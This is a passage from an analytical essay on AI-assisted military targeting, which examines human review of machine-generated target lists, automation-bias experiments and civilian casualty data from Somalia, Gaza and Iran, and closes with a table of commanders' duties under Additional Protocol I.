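Software has greatly reduced the number of people a military needs to run this process. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested the Maven Smart System in exercises. According to the paper, a targeting team of about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

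Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* quotes a Government Accountability Office report. The Army told the auditors that it had used AI to identify 55 targets a day on a recent deployment, and that more advanced tools could raise this to 5,000.

The table applies the four-hour assumption to these rates. The last column shows how much review time each target would get if 20 people spent one entire eight-hour shift reviewing targets.

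| Targets per day | One target every | Reviewers needed at four hours each | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 26 minutes | 28 | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 500 | 9.6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 2,500 | 1.9 minutes |

A small team could examine each target fairly thoroughly at 55 targets a day, but at 5,000 it would have almost no time for each one. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that AI could in a perfect world free people for larger decisions, such as whether a strike complies with the law. That happens only if commanders use the saved hours for review instead of for more targets.

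The Army comparison also doesn't show what the other 1,980 people used to do. Many of them probably passed messages and retyped coordinates, and losing that work would do no harm. Others may have examined images and questioned targets. Comparing how quickly and accurately two teams process targets doesn't show how many mislabeled buildings each would have noticed.

### What a reviewer needs besides time

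On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. According to a summary of that article by the Russian news site Lenta.ru, the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

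That is an opinion about what approval requires, and it does not establish how often approval fails. But the list is good, with two changes. The information has to include evidence that the machine did not supply, and the reviewer needs the skill to judge it.

The school that a database lists as a barracks shows what happens when one of these things is missing.

A reviewer with 30 seconds can confirm that the coordinates fall on a building and that the file is complete, but does not open a recent image, even if one is readily available. The frequency of such short reviews is disputed. Kahn and colleagues say the early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted. But an army can set a confidence level and also allow only 20 seconds to review each name.

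A reviewer who had an hour but only the target file would still miss the error, because everything in the file rests on the same wrong entry and so agrees with it. That reviewer may even end up more confident than one who had 30 seconds.

In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), which for five years would require commanders or operators to verify any target of an AI-enabled system with a secondary source. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes this as a check against a non-AI source. That could rule out a second AI program but allow the Pentagon's official target database, which is not an AI system and which was wrong in Minab. An officer there who compared a suggestion in Maven with the database entry behind it would have found that they matched.

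A reviewer with a new image still has to interpret it. A trained imagery analyst might recognize a school from a separate gate, a low wall and a painted yard, but a duty officer might see a building with a sports field, which many barracks also have.

Finally, a reviewer may recognize the school and still let the strike go ahead. In Gaza, one officer recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and US commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the attack on Iran. An officer may also be criticized the same day for holding back a real target, but may never find out about approving a wrong one.

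A rough way to combine these requirements is to multiply them:

chance of stopping a wrong strike = chance that the reviewer looks at the evidence × chance that the evidence reveals the error × chance that the reviewer recognizes it × chance that the reviewer refuses and the refusal holds

If each chance is 80 percent, the reviewer stops 41 percent of wrong strikes. Giving the reviewer enough time to look at the evidence in every case raises that to 51 percent. But if the evidence would reveal the error only 10 percent of the time, the same extra time raises the total from about 5 percent to about 6. More time helps most when there is something worth looking at. (The numbers are invented. In practice the chances also affect one another, since a reviewer who expects to be overruled has less reason to look.)

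The share of names that reviewers reject is a simple test of whether their review catches errors. If 10 percent of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject 1 percent of the list, they can catch no more than a tenth of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. The public accounts of Gaza and Minab give no rejection rates. A low rate would be hard to interpret without an estimate of the list's error rate, because reviewers would also reject few names from a very accurate list.

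### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report with case studies from driving, aviation and air defense, that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. These are either errors of commission, when a person acts on wrong advice, or errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

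*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) describes two experiments in which participants, 135 in the first and 423 in the second, played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a quick series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which it was. A robot gave an opinion, which was chosen at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

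Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time and their final answers about 50 percent, which is what guessing would produce. About two-thirds changed their minds when the robot disagreed, according to a summary from UC Merced, where Holbrook works. The robot's appearance mattered little. In the first experiment, a robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and in the second, people trusted the more humanlike robots only modestly more.

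Participants apparently took the task seriously. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and had urged them not to kill innocent people. But participants could not look at the marked pictures again, and nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they could not learn that the robot was useless. Someone who is unsure what they saw has some reason to consider a second opinion. The experiment is therefore most relevant to a reviewer who has no evidence to go back to.

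In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use the taper of an airplane's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the airplane obscured. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

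People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer worse at catching errors. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the result is weak evidence about real experts.

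Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Of the rounds with AI advice, the main analysis used only the easier ones, in which participants could see enough of the airplane to work out the answer.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
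|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (modeled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is more useful for judging a safeguard because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong. Even by this measure, cadets followed wrong advice only about one time in twelve, less than half as often as the public sample.

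This result is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues say it is the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It is less clear that the cadets' training in AI explains it. The cadets were much better at recognizing the airplanes to begin with. The public sample got 52 percent right in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. But the cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy, and the two surveys were three years apart.

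In one experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they were told it was still being tested. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable if such descriptions are accurate, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who hears that a sample of a target list was 90 percent correct may likewise trust the list more because of that figure, even after a change has made the list less reliable.

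Research outside the military is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online gig workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. The other four studies all used experts doing tasks like their own work. When experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

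Targeting staff are experts too, so there is reason to expect them to do better than Holbrook's volunteers. But better performance appears to come from incentives, and expertise doesn't guarantee the right ones. If superiors judge analysts by the number of targets they finish, as staff in Gaza described, they have the same reason to hurry as the gig workers.

### Does a deadline make it worse?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites one experiment in which time limits increased reliance and another in which they reduced it. The effect may depend on the task. A hurried person might ignore a machine's advice if checking it takes longer than doing the job themselves, but accept it if that takes only one click.

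An earlier pathology experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 specialists to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice and sometimes under a time limit. The advice improved their accuracy overall, but in 7 percent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. The time limit did not make these errors more common, though it seemed to make them more serious. The sample was small, so this is only suggestive.

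The airplane experiments set a limit of 10 or 7 seconds in every test round, so they can't show how people would have done without a deadline. They also don't reproduce the weeks of sustained pressure in an air campaign. And they measured how people respond to advice after looking at the evidence, which a targeting officer with 20 seconds may not have time to do. A deadline can therefore cause officers to miss errors by limiting what they see, even if it doesn't make them more trusting.

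### Why rare errors slip past

Even a skilled reviewer with time and good images has trouble finding something that almost never appears. In a 2005 experiment published in Nature, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool, as an airport screener searches bags for a weapon. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. They gave up sooner because they had learned that there was usually nothing to find.

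Giving up sooner is partly sensible. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and a careful reviewer questions 8 of those 10, along with 10 percent of the 990 correct targets. Of the reviewer's 107 objections, 99 are needless. After a week of hearing that most of these objections were unfounded, the reviewer will probably raise fewer.

More accurate software makes errors harder to catch, because users are less alert when they see fewer failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

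More accurate software can lead to fewer wrong strikes even if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose one program gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, leaving 50. A better program gets only 20 wrong, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch a fifth, leaving 16. The danger is that a commander will assume reviewers still catch half and expect 10 wrong strikes instead of 16.

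If such errors are rare, that could help explain why nobody caught the one at Minab. Nobody outside the military knows whether the school was the only civilian site wrongly listed among 1,000 targets, but if it was, a reviewer handling 40 files a day would see such an error on average once every 25 working days.

The idea that people miss errors because they are rare fits Gaza much less well. If about one name in ten was wrong, as the army's reported check of Lavender implied, an officer who handled 40 names a day would have had about four wrong ones. Checking only that the target was male could not reveal most of these errors, and more alertness would have helped little without better evidence.

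### People who distrust machines too much

People also reject good advice from software, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. A reviewer who distrusts software could make the same mistake by dismissing a warning that a supposed barracks looks like a school.

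It is hard to say how common this is. The West Point study reports algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds for both groups, more than ten times the cadets' rate of automation bias. But the figure seems to count every round in which the advice was right and the participant kept the first answer. Many of those participants had already answered correctly, so they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer, so the 45 percent is weak evidence that officers distrust AI.

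The pathologists did better on average with AI help than without it. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help usually outperformed people without it, but that on average the pair did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, perhaps because people could not tell when to overrule it.

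In the Pentagon's 2024 figures, human analysts were still much better than Maven at identifying objects, so adding a person should have helped. Software may since have overtaken people on some tasks. Where it has, a person who merely approves its output may add little or even make the result worse. But that person could still be better at other parts of the job, such as noticing that the reason for attacking a building no longer makes sense.

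Whether people catch errors also depends on how their work is arranged. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best remedies for automation bias make people think critically and verify the machine's output themselves. Explanations of a program's answer can backfire if they are too simple or too hard to follow, particularly for people who know little about AI. For example, a screen that lists five reasons for calling a building a barracks may be more persuasive but no more accurate.

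One way to make people verify a label is to hide it at first. An analyst looks at a recent image, writes down what the building appears to be, and only then sees what the database calls it. Participants in the airplane and drone experiments also answered before they received advice. Answering first did not protect Holbrook's participants from wrong advice, but they had only their memories to rely on. Most cadets, who could see the airplane, kept their answers when the advice was wrong. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that being able to see the evidence caused the different results, though that is the most natural explanation.

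### From the laboratory to an air campaign

The experiments probably understate, in some respects, how well people would catch errors in war. Holbrook's robot was no more accurate than chance, and no military would knowingly field a program that inaccurate. Real targeting staff have training and colleagues, and when the target is a fixed building they can usually ask for another day. They also know that a mistake may kill people, and no simulation can reproduce that knowledge.

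In other respects the experiments may overstate how well officers would catch errors. Wrong advice was common in all three of the military-style tasks, so participants had more reason to stay alert than an officer whose software is nearly always right. The sessions were short (the cadets took a median of 12 minutes), and participants were not working repeated night shifts or for a superior waiting for more targets. Each participant also made a judgment before seeing the machine's advice, whereas an approving officer usually sees the recommendation first.

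Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures can do harm even if no individual is biased. If an army's rules have officers trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, officers who follow the rules will approve bad targets, and an experiment on individual judgment will not detect the problem. The researchers suggest testing teams, as well as sergeants and mid-career officers, who may behave differently from 22-year-old cadets.

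The airplane experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. Participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider. In the Minab case, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but it did not. If they took the missing flag to mean the record was sound, they made an error of omission, and the West Point results don't show how often trained officers do that.

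## Has automated targeting raised or lowered civilian deaths?

Supporters of targeting software who say it reduces harm usually mean that each strike kills fewer civilians, while critics tend to point to the total number of dead. Both can be right about the same war, because a military whose strikes become safer may also strike far more often. A third measure is the gap between the casualty estimates and the actual death toll, which indicates how well commanders understood what they were approving.

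In this invented example, a military introduces software that finds targets and estimates casualties.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 400 |
| Civilian deaths the military expected | 180 | 240 |
| Civilians killed | 200 | 400 |
| Deaths per strike | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths beyond the estimate | 20 | 160 |

The military now strikes four times as often and kills half as many civilians per strike, so total civilian deaths have doubled from 200 to 400. A spokesperson could truthfully say that strikes have become safer, but deaths per strike would have had to fall by three quarters to keep the total at 200. The casualty estimates have also become less accurate. They used to be 10 percent too low and are now 40 percent too low.

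Good estimates don't imply few deaths either. A commander who expects to kill 100 civilians and kills exactly 100 has made a perfect estimate.

*Israeli Civilian Harm Mitigation in Gaza*, written by former Pentagon adviser Larry Lewis for Just Security in early 2024, also measures the share of attacks that harm civilians and the average harm in each of those attacks. Multiplying the two gives the harm per attack. Separating them helps identify causes, because misidentified targets mostly raise the share, while bigger bombs and more crowded buildings mostly raise the average.

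### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 18 November 2026) is the only published before-and-after comparison of a US campaign. It examines US strikes in Somalia using the records of Airwars, the group that documented the deaths in Minab. The Intercept ran the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. US forces had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab in Somalia for more than a decade when they began using Project Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle air base in December 2017. The journalist Katrina Manson established that date in a book on the project.

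The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the Intercept article. The last row is calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
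| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Both total civilian deaths and deaths per strike rose. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

The higher rate seems to come from a larger share of strikes harming civilians, since the harmful strikes were not deadlier than before. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians in the earlier period and about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the later one, with between two and three deaths per harmful strike in both. These numbers are small enough that, even if the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two shares perhaps one time in four or five. The rise in the number of strikes is much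 too large to be chance.

The rules for strikes also changed, which makes it harder to blame Maven for civilian deaths. In March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020), President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities." This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the risk to civilians from each one, even without new software.

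The rules loosened about nine months before Maven arrived, which further complicates the comparison because the "before" period covers roughly 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones. Comparing the nine months before Maven arrived with the nine after it arrived would remove part of the problem but leave very few strikes to compare.

The later history suggests that policy affects how often the US strikes Somalia more than software does. Common Dreams cites counts by Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com, based on US Africa Command's data. Barack Obama launched 48 strikes in eight years, Trump launched 63 in 2019 alone, and Joe Biden launched 51 in four years. The Pentagon kept developing Maven throughout Biden's term, yet strikes fell. After Trump returned and loosened the rules again, strikes reached 124 in 2025, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes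 in Somalia* (2026).

The counts themselves are also in doubt. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. The study also seems to have included some of the weaker reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* page gives a total of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents that the US confirmed or at least two credible sources reported, but the study's two periods alone have a combined minimum of 104. Including weaker reports doesn't necessarily bias the comparison, because the same criteria apply to both periods, but it does make both figures less certain.

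The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. According to Shabibi, there is also no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the data. If Maven made each strike safer, the benefit was too small to outweigh the other changes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, whereas they would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep total deaths at 25 across 153 strikes.

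### What the Gaza data show

Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* covers 606 incidents that killed or injured civilians in Gaza between 7 and 31 October 2023. The incidents killed at least 5,139 civilians, including at least 1,900 children. The deadliest month Airwars had previously documented was March 2017, when the US-led coalition killed at least 1,470 civilians in Iraq during the battle for Mosul.

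Airwars concludes that Gaza was also the deadliest conflict it had documented by the number killed per incident, but its figures support this less clearly than they support the claim about the total. It counted 65 incidents in Gaza that killed at least 20 civilians, compared with 26 in Iraq that March, but the number of such incidents rises with the number of strikes. The share of deadly incidents with at least ten deaths is a better guide. It was just over a third in Gaza and just under a third in Mosul. On this evidence, a deadly strike in Gaza was about as lethal as one in the worst month of Mosul. The main difference was the number of deadly strikes, which was several times higher in Gaza.

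Airwars does not record strikes that harm no civilians, so its data alone cannot give deaths per strike. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it had attacked more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days, which at a steady pace means about 11,000 in the 25 days Airwars covered. Dividing Airwars' count of civilian deaths by that number gives a rough figure of at least 46 deaths per 100 targets. The true rate was probably higher, because Airwars had yet to publish about 200 more incidents from the period.

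Lewis reached a similar number using a different method. He started with about 29,200 deaths reported by Gaza's health ministry up to 20 February 2024, then subtracted the 12,000 fighters the IDF said it had killed and an allowance for natural deaths. He divided the result by 29,000 reported air strikes to get at least 54 civilian deaths per 100 strikes, though his inputs give 53. For the US-led campaign in Raqqa, Syria, in 2017, he calculated 1.7 per 100 strikes from the Pentagon's death count and 7.0 from Airwars' count.

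Lewis's count of deaths in Gaza includes people killed by artillery and ground troops, but he divides it by air strikes alone, which inflates the rate. He does not mention this weakness. But he also accepts an IDF figure for dead fighters that he considers extremely unlikely, which lowers the rate. These errors would have to be enormous to account for an eightfold gap.

### Why the Gaza figures cannot isolate the software

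Neither calculation estimates how many people would have died without the software. The IDF also loosened its casualty cut-offs after 7 October, as described earlier, and targeted junior suspects it would previously have left alone. In the first week it dropped about 6,000 bombs, or more than 850 a day. The coalition dropped at most 500 in a day during the Raqqa battle. Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* cites a US intelligence assessment that nearly half of the munitions used in the first two months were unguided.

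These changes depended on one another. An army that will not risk civilians to kill junior suspects has little use for a long list of them, and a cut-off of 15 or 20 cannot cause many deaths if the army has few targets to apply it to. To isolate the software's effect, an analyst would need to compare strikes on targets the software proposed with strikes on similar people whom officers found, where the type of bomb and the cut-off were the same. The IDF has not published the data for this comparison.

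A comparison with Israel's 2021 war helps a little. The IDF already had software then that proposed 100 targets a day. Airwars found that a civilian killed in that war died alongside eight family members on average, compared with 14 in October 2023. Since Israel had target-generating software in both wars, having it cannot by itself explain the increase, though the IDF used it much more widely in 2023. Airwars notes that families were also sheltering together in whichever home or apartment block seemed safest. This would have made each strike deadlier, and the phone-based occupancy estimates would have missed it.

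Some analysts reject the comparisons with US campaigns altogether. A War on the Rocks article argues that critics judge Gaza against an idealized view of Iraq and Afghanistan, and that Gaza was a more intense urban war than either. This is a reasonable objection to using Raqqa as a benchmark for Israel's conduct, and it applies equally to using the comparison to show that software helped.

Others compare civilian deaths with fighters' deaths. *Analysis on the rocks*, a paper from the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, argues that about three civilians died in Gaza for each fighter, and that this ratio is normal for intense urban combat and perhaps lower than in Mosul. Its figures imply ratios of about two to one in Gaza and five to one in Mosul, which would support its case better. But the result depends almost entirely on how many of the dead were fighters. Crawford (2025) cites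 a classified Israeli military database, reported by the Guardian, which indicates that 83 percent of the Palestinians killed up to May 2025 were civilians, or about five for each fighter. If the database is right, the Gaza ratio is no better than the one for Mosul. Lavender was also reportedly used to help decide who counted as a militant, so a ratio based on the army's own labels could look better simply because the software had labeled more people as militants.

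### Comparing estimates with the dead

Very few casualty estimates have become public alongside a reliable count of the people killed. Most of the American examples come from Pentagon records that The New York Times published in 2021. Planners expected no civilian deaths from the strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, where as many as 70 people died, or from a January 2017 strike in Mosul, which killed 16. The Israeli example is a school in Gaza where three times as many civilians died as the army had expected to be there.

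These cases attracted attention because they went badly, so they can't show how far off a typical estimate is. Reporters would rarely cover a strike that was expected to kill five civilians and killed none. Both American strikes took place before Maven reached the battlefield, so large errors occurred before the software was in use. Showing that automation has made estimates worse would require evidence that earlier estimates were more accurate.

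The Airwars data allow one indirect test. Officers said the cut-off for strikes on junior suspects in Gaza was 15 or 20 civilian deaths in the first weeks. In October 2023 alone, Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, a count the New York Times cited (Airwars, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*). Some of those were strikes on senior commanders, for which the army accepted many more civilian deaths. Others may have been strikes on junior suspects with estimates that were too low, which a cut-off tends to let through, as an earlier section explained. If the IDF released its estimates for the 136 strikes, it would be easy to tell the two groups apart.

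A military could compare estimated with actual civilian deaths for all its strikes, but only if it counts the dead accurately, and official counts are often far below outside ones. The Pentagon attributed 178 civilian deaths to the Raqqa campaign. Lewis, who helped write an independent assessment of the campaign for the Pentagon, says his team found Airwars' figure of 744 more realistic. If planners had expected 200 deaths in Raqqa, their estimate would have been slightly too high by the Pentagon's count but would have missed nearly three quarters of the deaths Airwars counted.

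Airwars counts at least 91 civilian deaths in Somalia, of which the US has confirmed five. In 2019, Africa Command said it had killed 800 militants in 110 strikes and no civilians. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International USA told The Intercept (2019) that this was "just not plausible." The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty had investigated five strikes that killed 14 people, and that Africa Command rejected all of its findings. A program trained on official results like these would predict that strikes in Somalia almost never kill civilians.

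### How accurate is Maven?

According to Manson's book, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes there "weren't as high," presumably meaning risks to the military.

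By 2024, Maven was about 60 percent accurate by the Pentagon's own figures, still well behind human analysts. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that US officials told Bloomberg accuracy could still fall below 30 percent in deserts, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure. AI has improved so much since 2024 that the old figures are a poor guide to what Maven can do now.

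A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how often a program makes the error that matters most to civilians, which is labeling civilian objects as military ones. A program could label a few buses as troop carriers with little effect on its accuracy, and people may die as a result. If it instead missed half the tanks in a set of images, its accuracy would be poor, but those mistakes would put no civilians at risk.

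Even a correct detection can lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was pointed at the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm laborer riding home with two friends, later told NPR that the strike killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

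Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was in judging who was inside, which no measure of object recognition counts. With more sensitive detection, commanders have to make that judgment about more objects, often in seconds.

### The case that automation saves lives

Supporters can reasonably argue that all these comparisons use the wrong baseline, and that the right one is how many civilians would have died if the same military had fought the same war without the software. If commanders have orders to hit 1,000 targets this week regardless, a program that supplies better information about each one will probably save lives. Faster strikes might also shorten a war, though nobody has shown that they did so in Gaza or Iran.

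So the effect on total civilian deaths depends largely on what limits the number of strikes. In Somalia the limit seems to have been policy, so software that improved each decision could have reduced the total. In Gaza the limit was often a shortage of targets. Israel used to run out of them in earlier wars, and it reportedly ran short again in the first days of this one. Where targets are scarce, software that finds more of them will increase the number of strikes, and each strike must then kill far fewer civilians on average just to keep total deaths level.

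One argument for the software is that it can use more information than a person could read. The Gospel reportedly combines intercepted communications, reports from informants, satellite images, drone video and other sources. But *Unhuman Killings* cites a 2021 report by JINSA, a Washington think tank, that the IDF had billions of pieces of intelligence on militants but had kept no records of targets that analysts examined and rejected. A program trained on such data may recognize militants well and still be bad at ruling civilians out. The IDF may have fixed this since.

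Another argument is that software could find buildings whose use has changed. Minab is the best example, because the wall between the school and the base was visible in satellite images for about a decade. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that the school and the base were fewer than 100 yards apart. Current software can easily compare images taken years apart, but there is no public record of a military using it to take a site off a target list. Palantir added its check for inconsistent intelligence only after the strike on the school.

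The Israeli officer B. made a third argument, that software is steadier than a grieving soldier. Software does apply the same rule every time, and a grieving officer may not, but no published study has compared the two in targeting. A program with a bad rule will also apply it to everyone, and people still choose the rule. In Gaza, commanders set the cut-offs and the scores that made someone a target in the weeks after the deadliest attack in Israel's history, so any anger they felt could affect thousands of strikes.

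Israeli officials have said that AI gives them more accurate estimates of collateral damage and fewer targeting errors. A Palantir spokesperson, answering questions about the Somalia study, called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war." Neither Israel nor Palantir has released data to support these claims. After US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described a narrower advantage to Bloomberg: the "benefit that you get from algorithms is speed."

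The best-documented fall in civilian deaths came from recording and studying incidents, a much simpler method than automated targeting. In late 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan began recording data on every incident that might have harmed civilians. Analysts looked for patterns, commanders changed their orders, and civilian casualties fell by about 20 percent in the first year, according to Lewis, who worked in this field. Automation could help with this work because software is good at finding patterns in records, but someone first has to record the harm.

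### What militaries would have to release

Each claim could be tested with records that a military either has or could start keeping.

| Claim | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| Software makes each strike safer | For every strike: whether software proposed the target, the target type, the weapon, the cut-off in force and the civilians killed |
| Software makes estimates more accurate | The estimate for each strike beside a later count that includes evidence from the ground |
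| Software finds changed buildings | Results on a test list with known schools and clinics mixed in, including how many real military sites it flagged by mistake |
| Software is steadier than people | Verdicts by the software and by several officers on the same old files, where the truth is now known |
| Reviewers remove the software's errors | The number of targets proposed and rejected, with the reasons |

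Much of this could be released as totals or after a delay, without naming sources or targets. *Unhuman Killings* asked Israel for several of these figures in December 2023, including the share of the Gospel's targets that people approved and the systems' error rates.

Even full records of the war in Iran might not show whether Maven saved lives. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there, so there are hardly any strikes without it for comparison. Researchers would learn more from a campaign in which some units received the software months before others while all followed the same rules.

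Measuring how automated targeting affects civilian deaths also requires knowing which strikes used it. US strikes in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said AI had helped identify the targets, but Central Command later told The Independent and Airwars that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has since created a standard label for AI-produced intelligence. Copying that label into each strike's record would be an easy first step toward identifying which strikes used AI.

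In Somalia, by contrast, the US military is disclosing less. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and its assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). By 3 December 2026, the command had announced 106 strikes for the year.

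## What must a commander check under the laws of war?

Lawyers judge a decision to attack by what the people who made it knew, or should have found out, beforehand, so a death toll alone does not show whether a strike was lawful. The fullest statement of the law of war is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

| Duty | Articles | What it means for a computed target file |
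|---|---|---|
| Attack only fighters and military objectives | 48, 51, 52 | A building must qualify now, whatever it was when an analyst labeled it |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | Someone has to check the label against evidence |
| Presume civilian status in case of doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | An open question about a person or a school counts against attacking |
| Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | The casualty estimate covers only one side of the comparison |
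| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | 57(2)(b) | New information has to reach someone who can still stop the strike |

Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and a choice of weapons and methods that keeps harm to them low.

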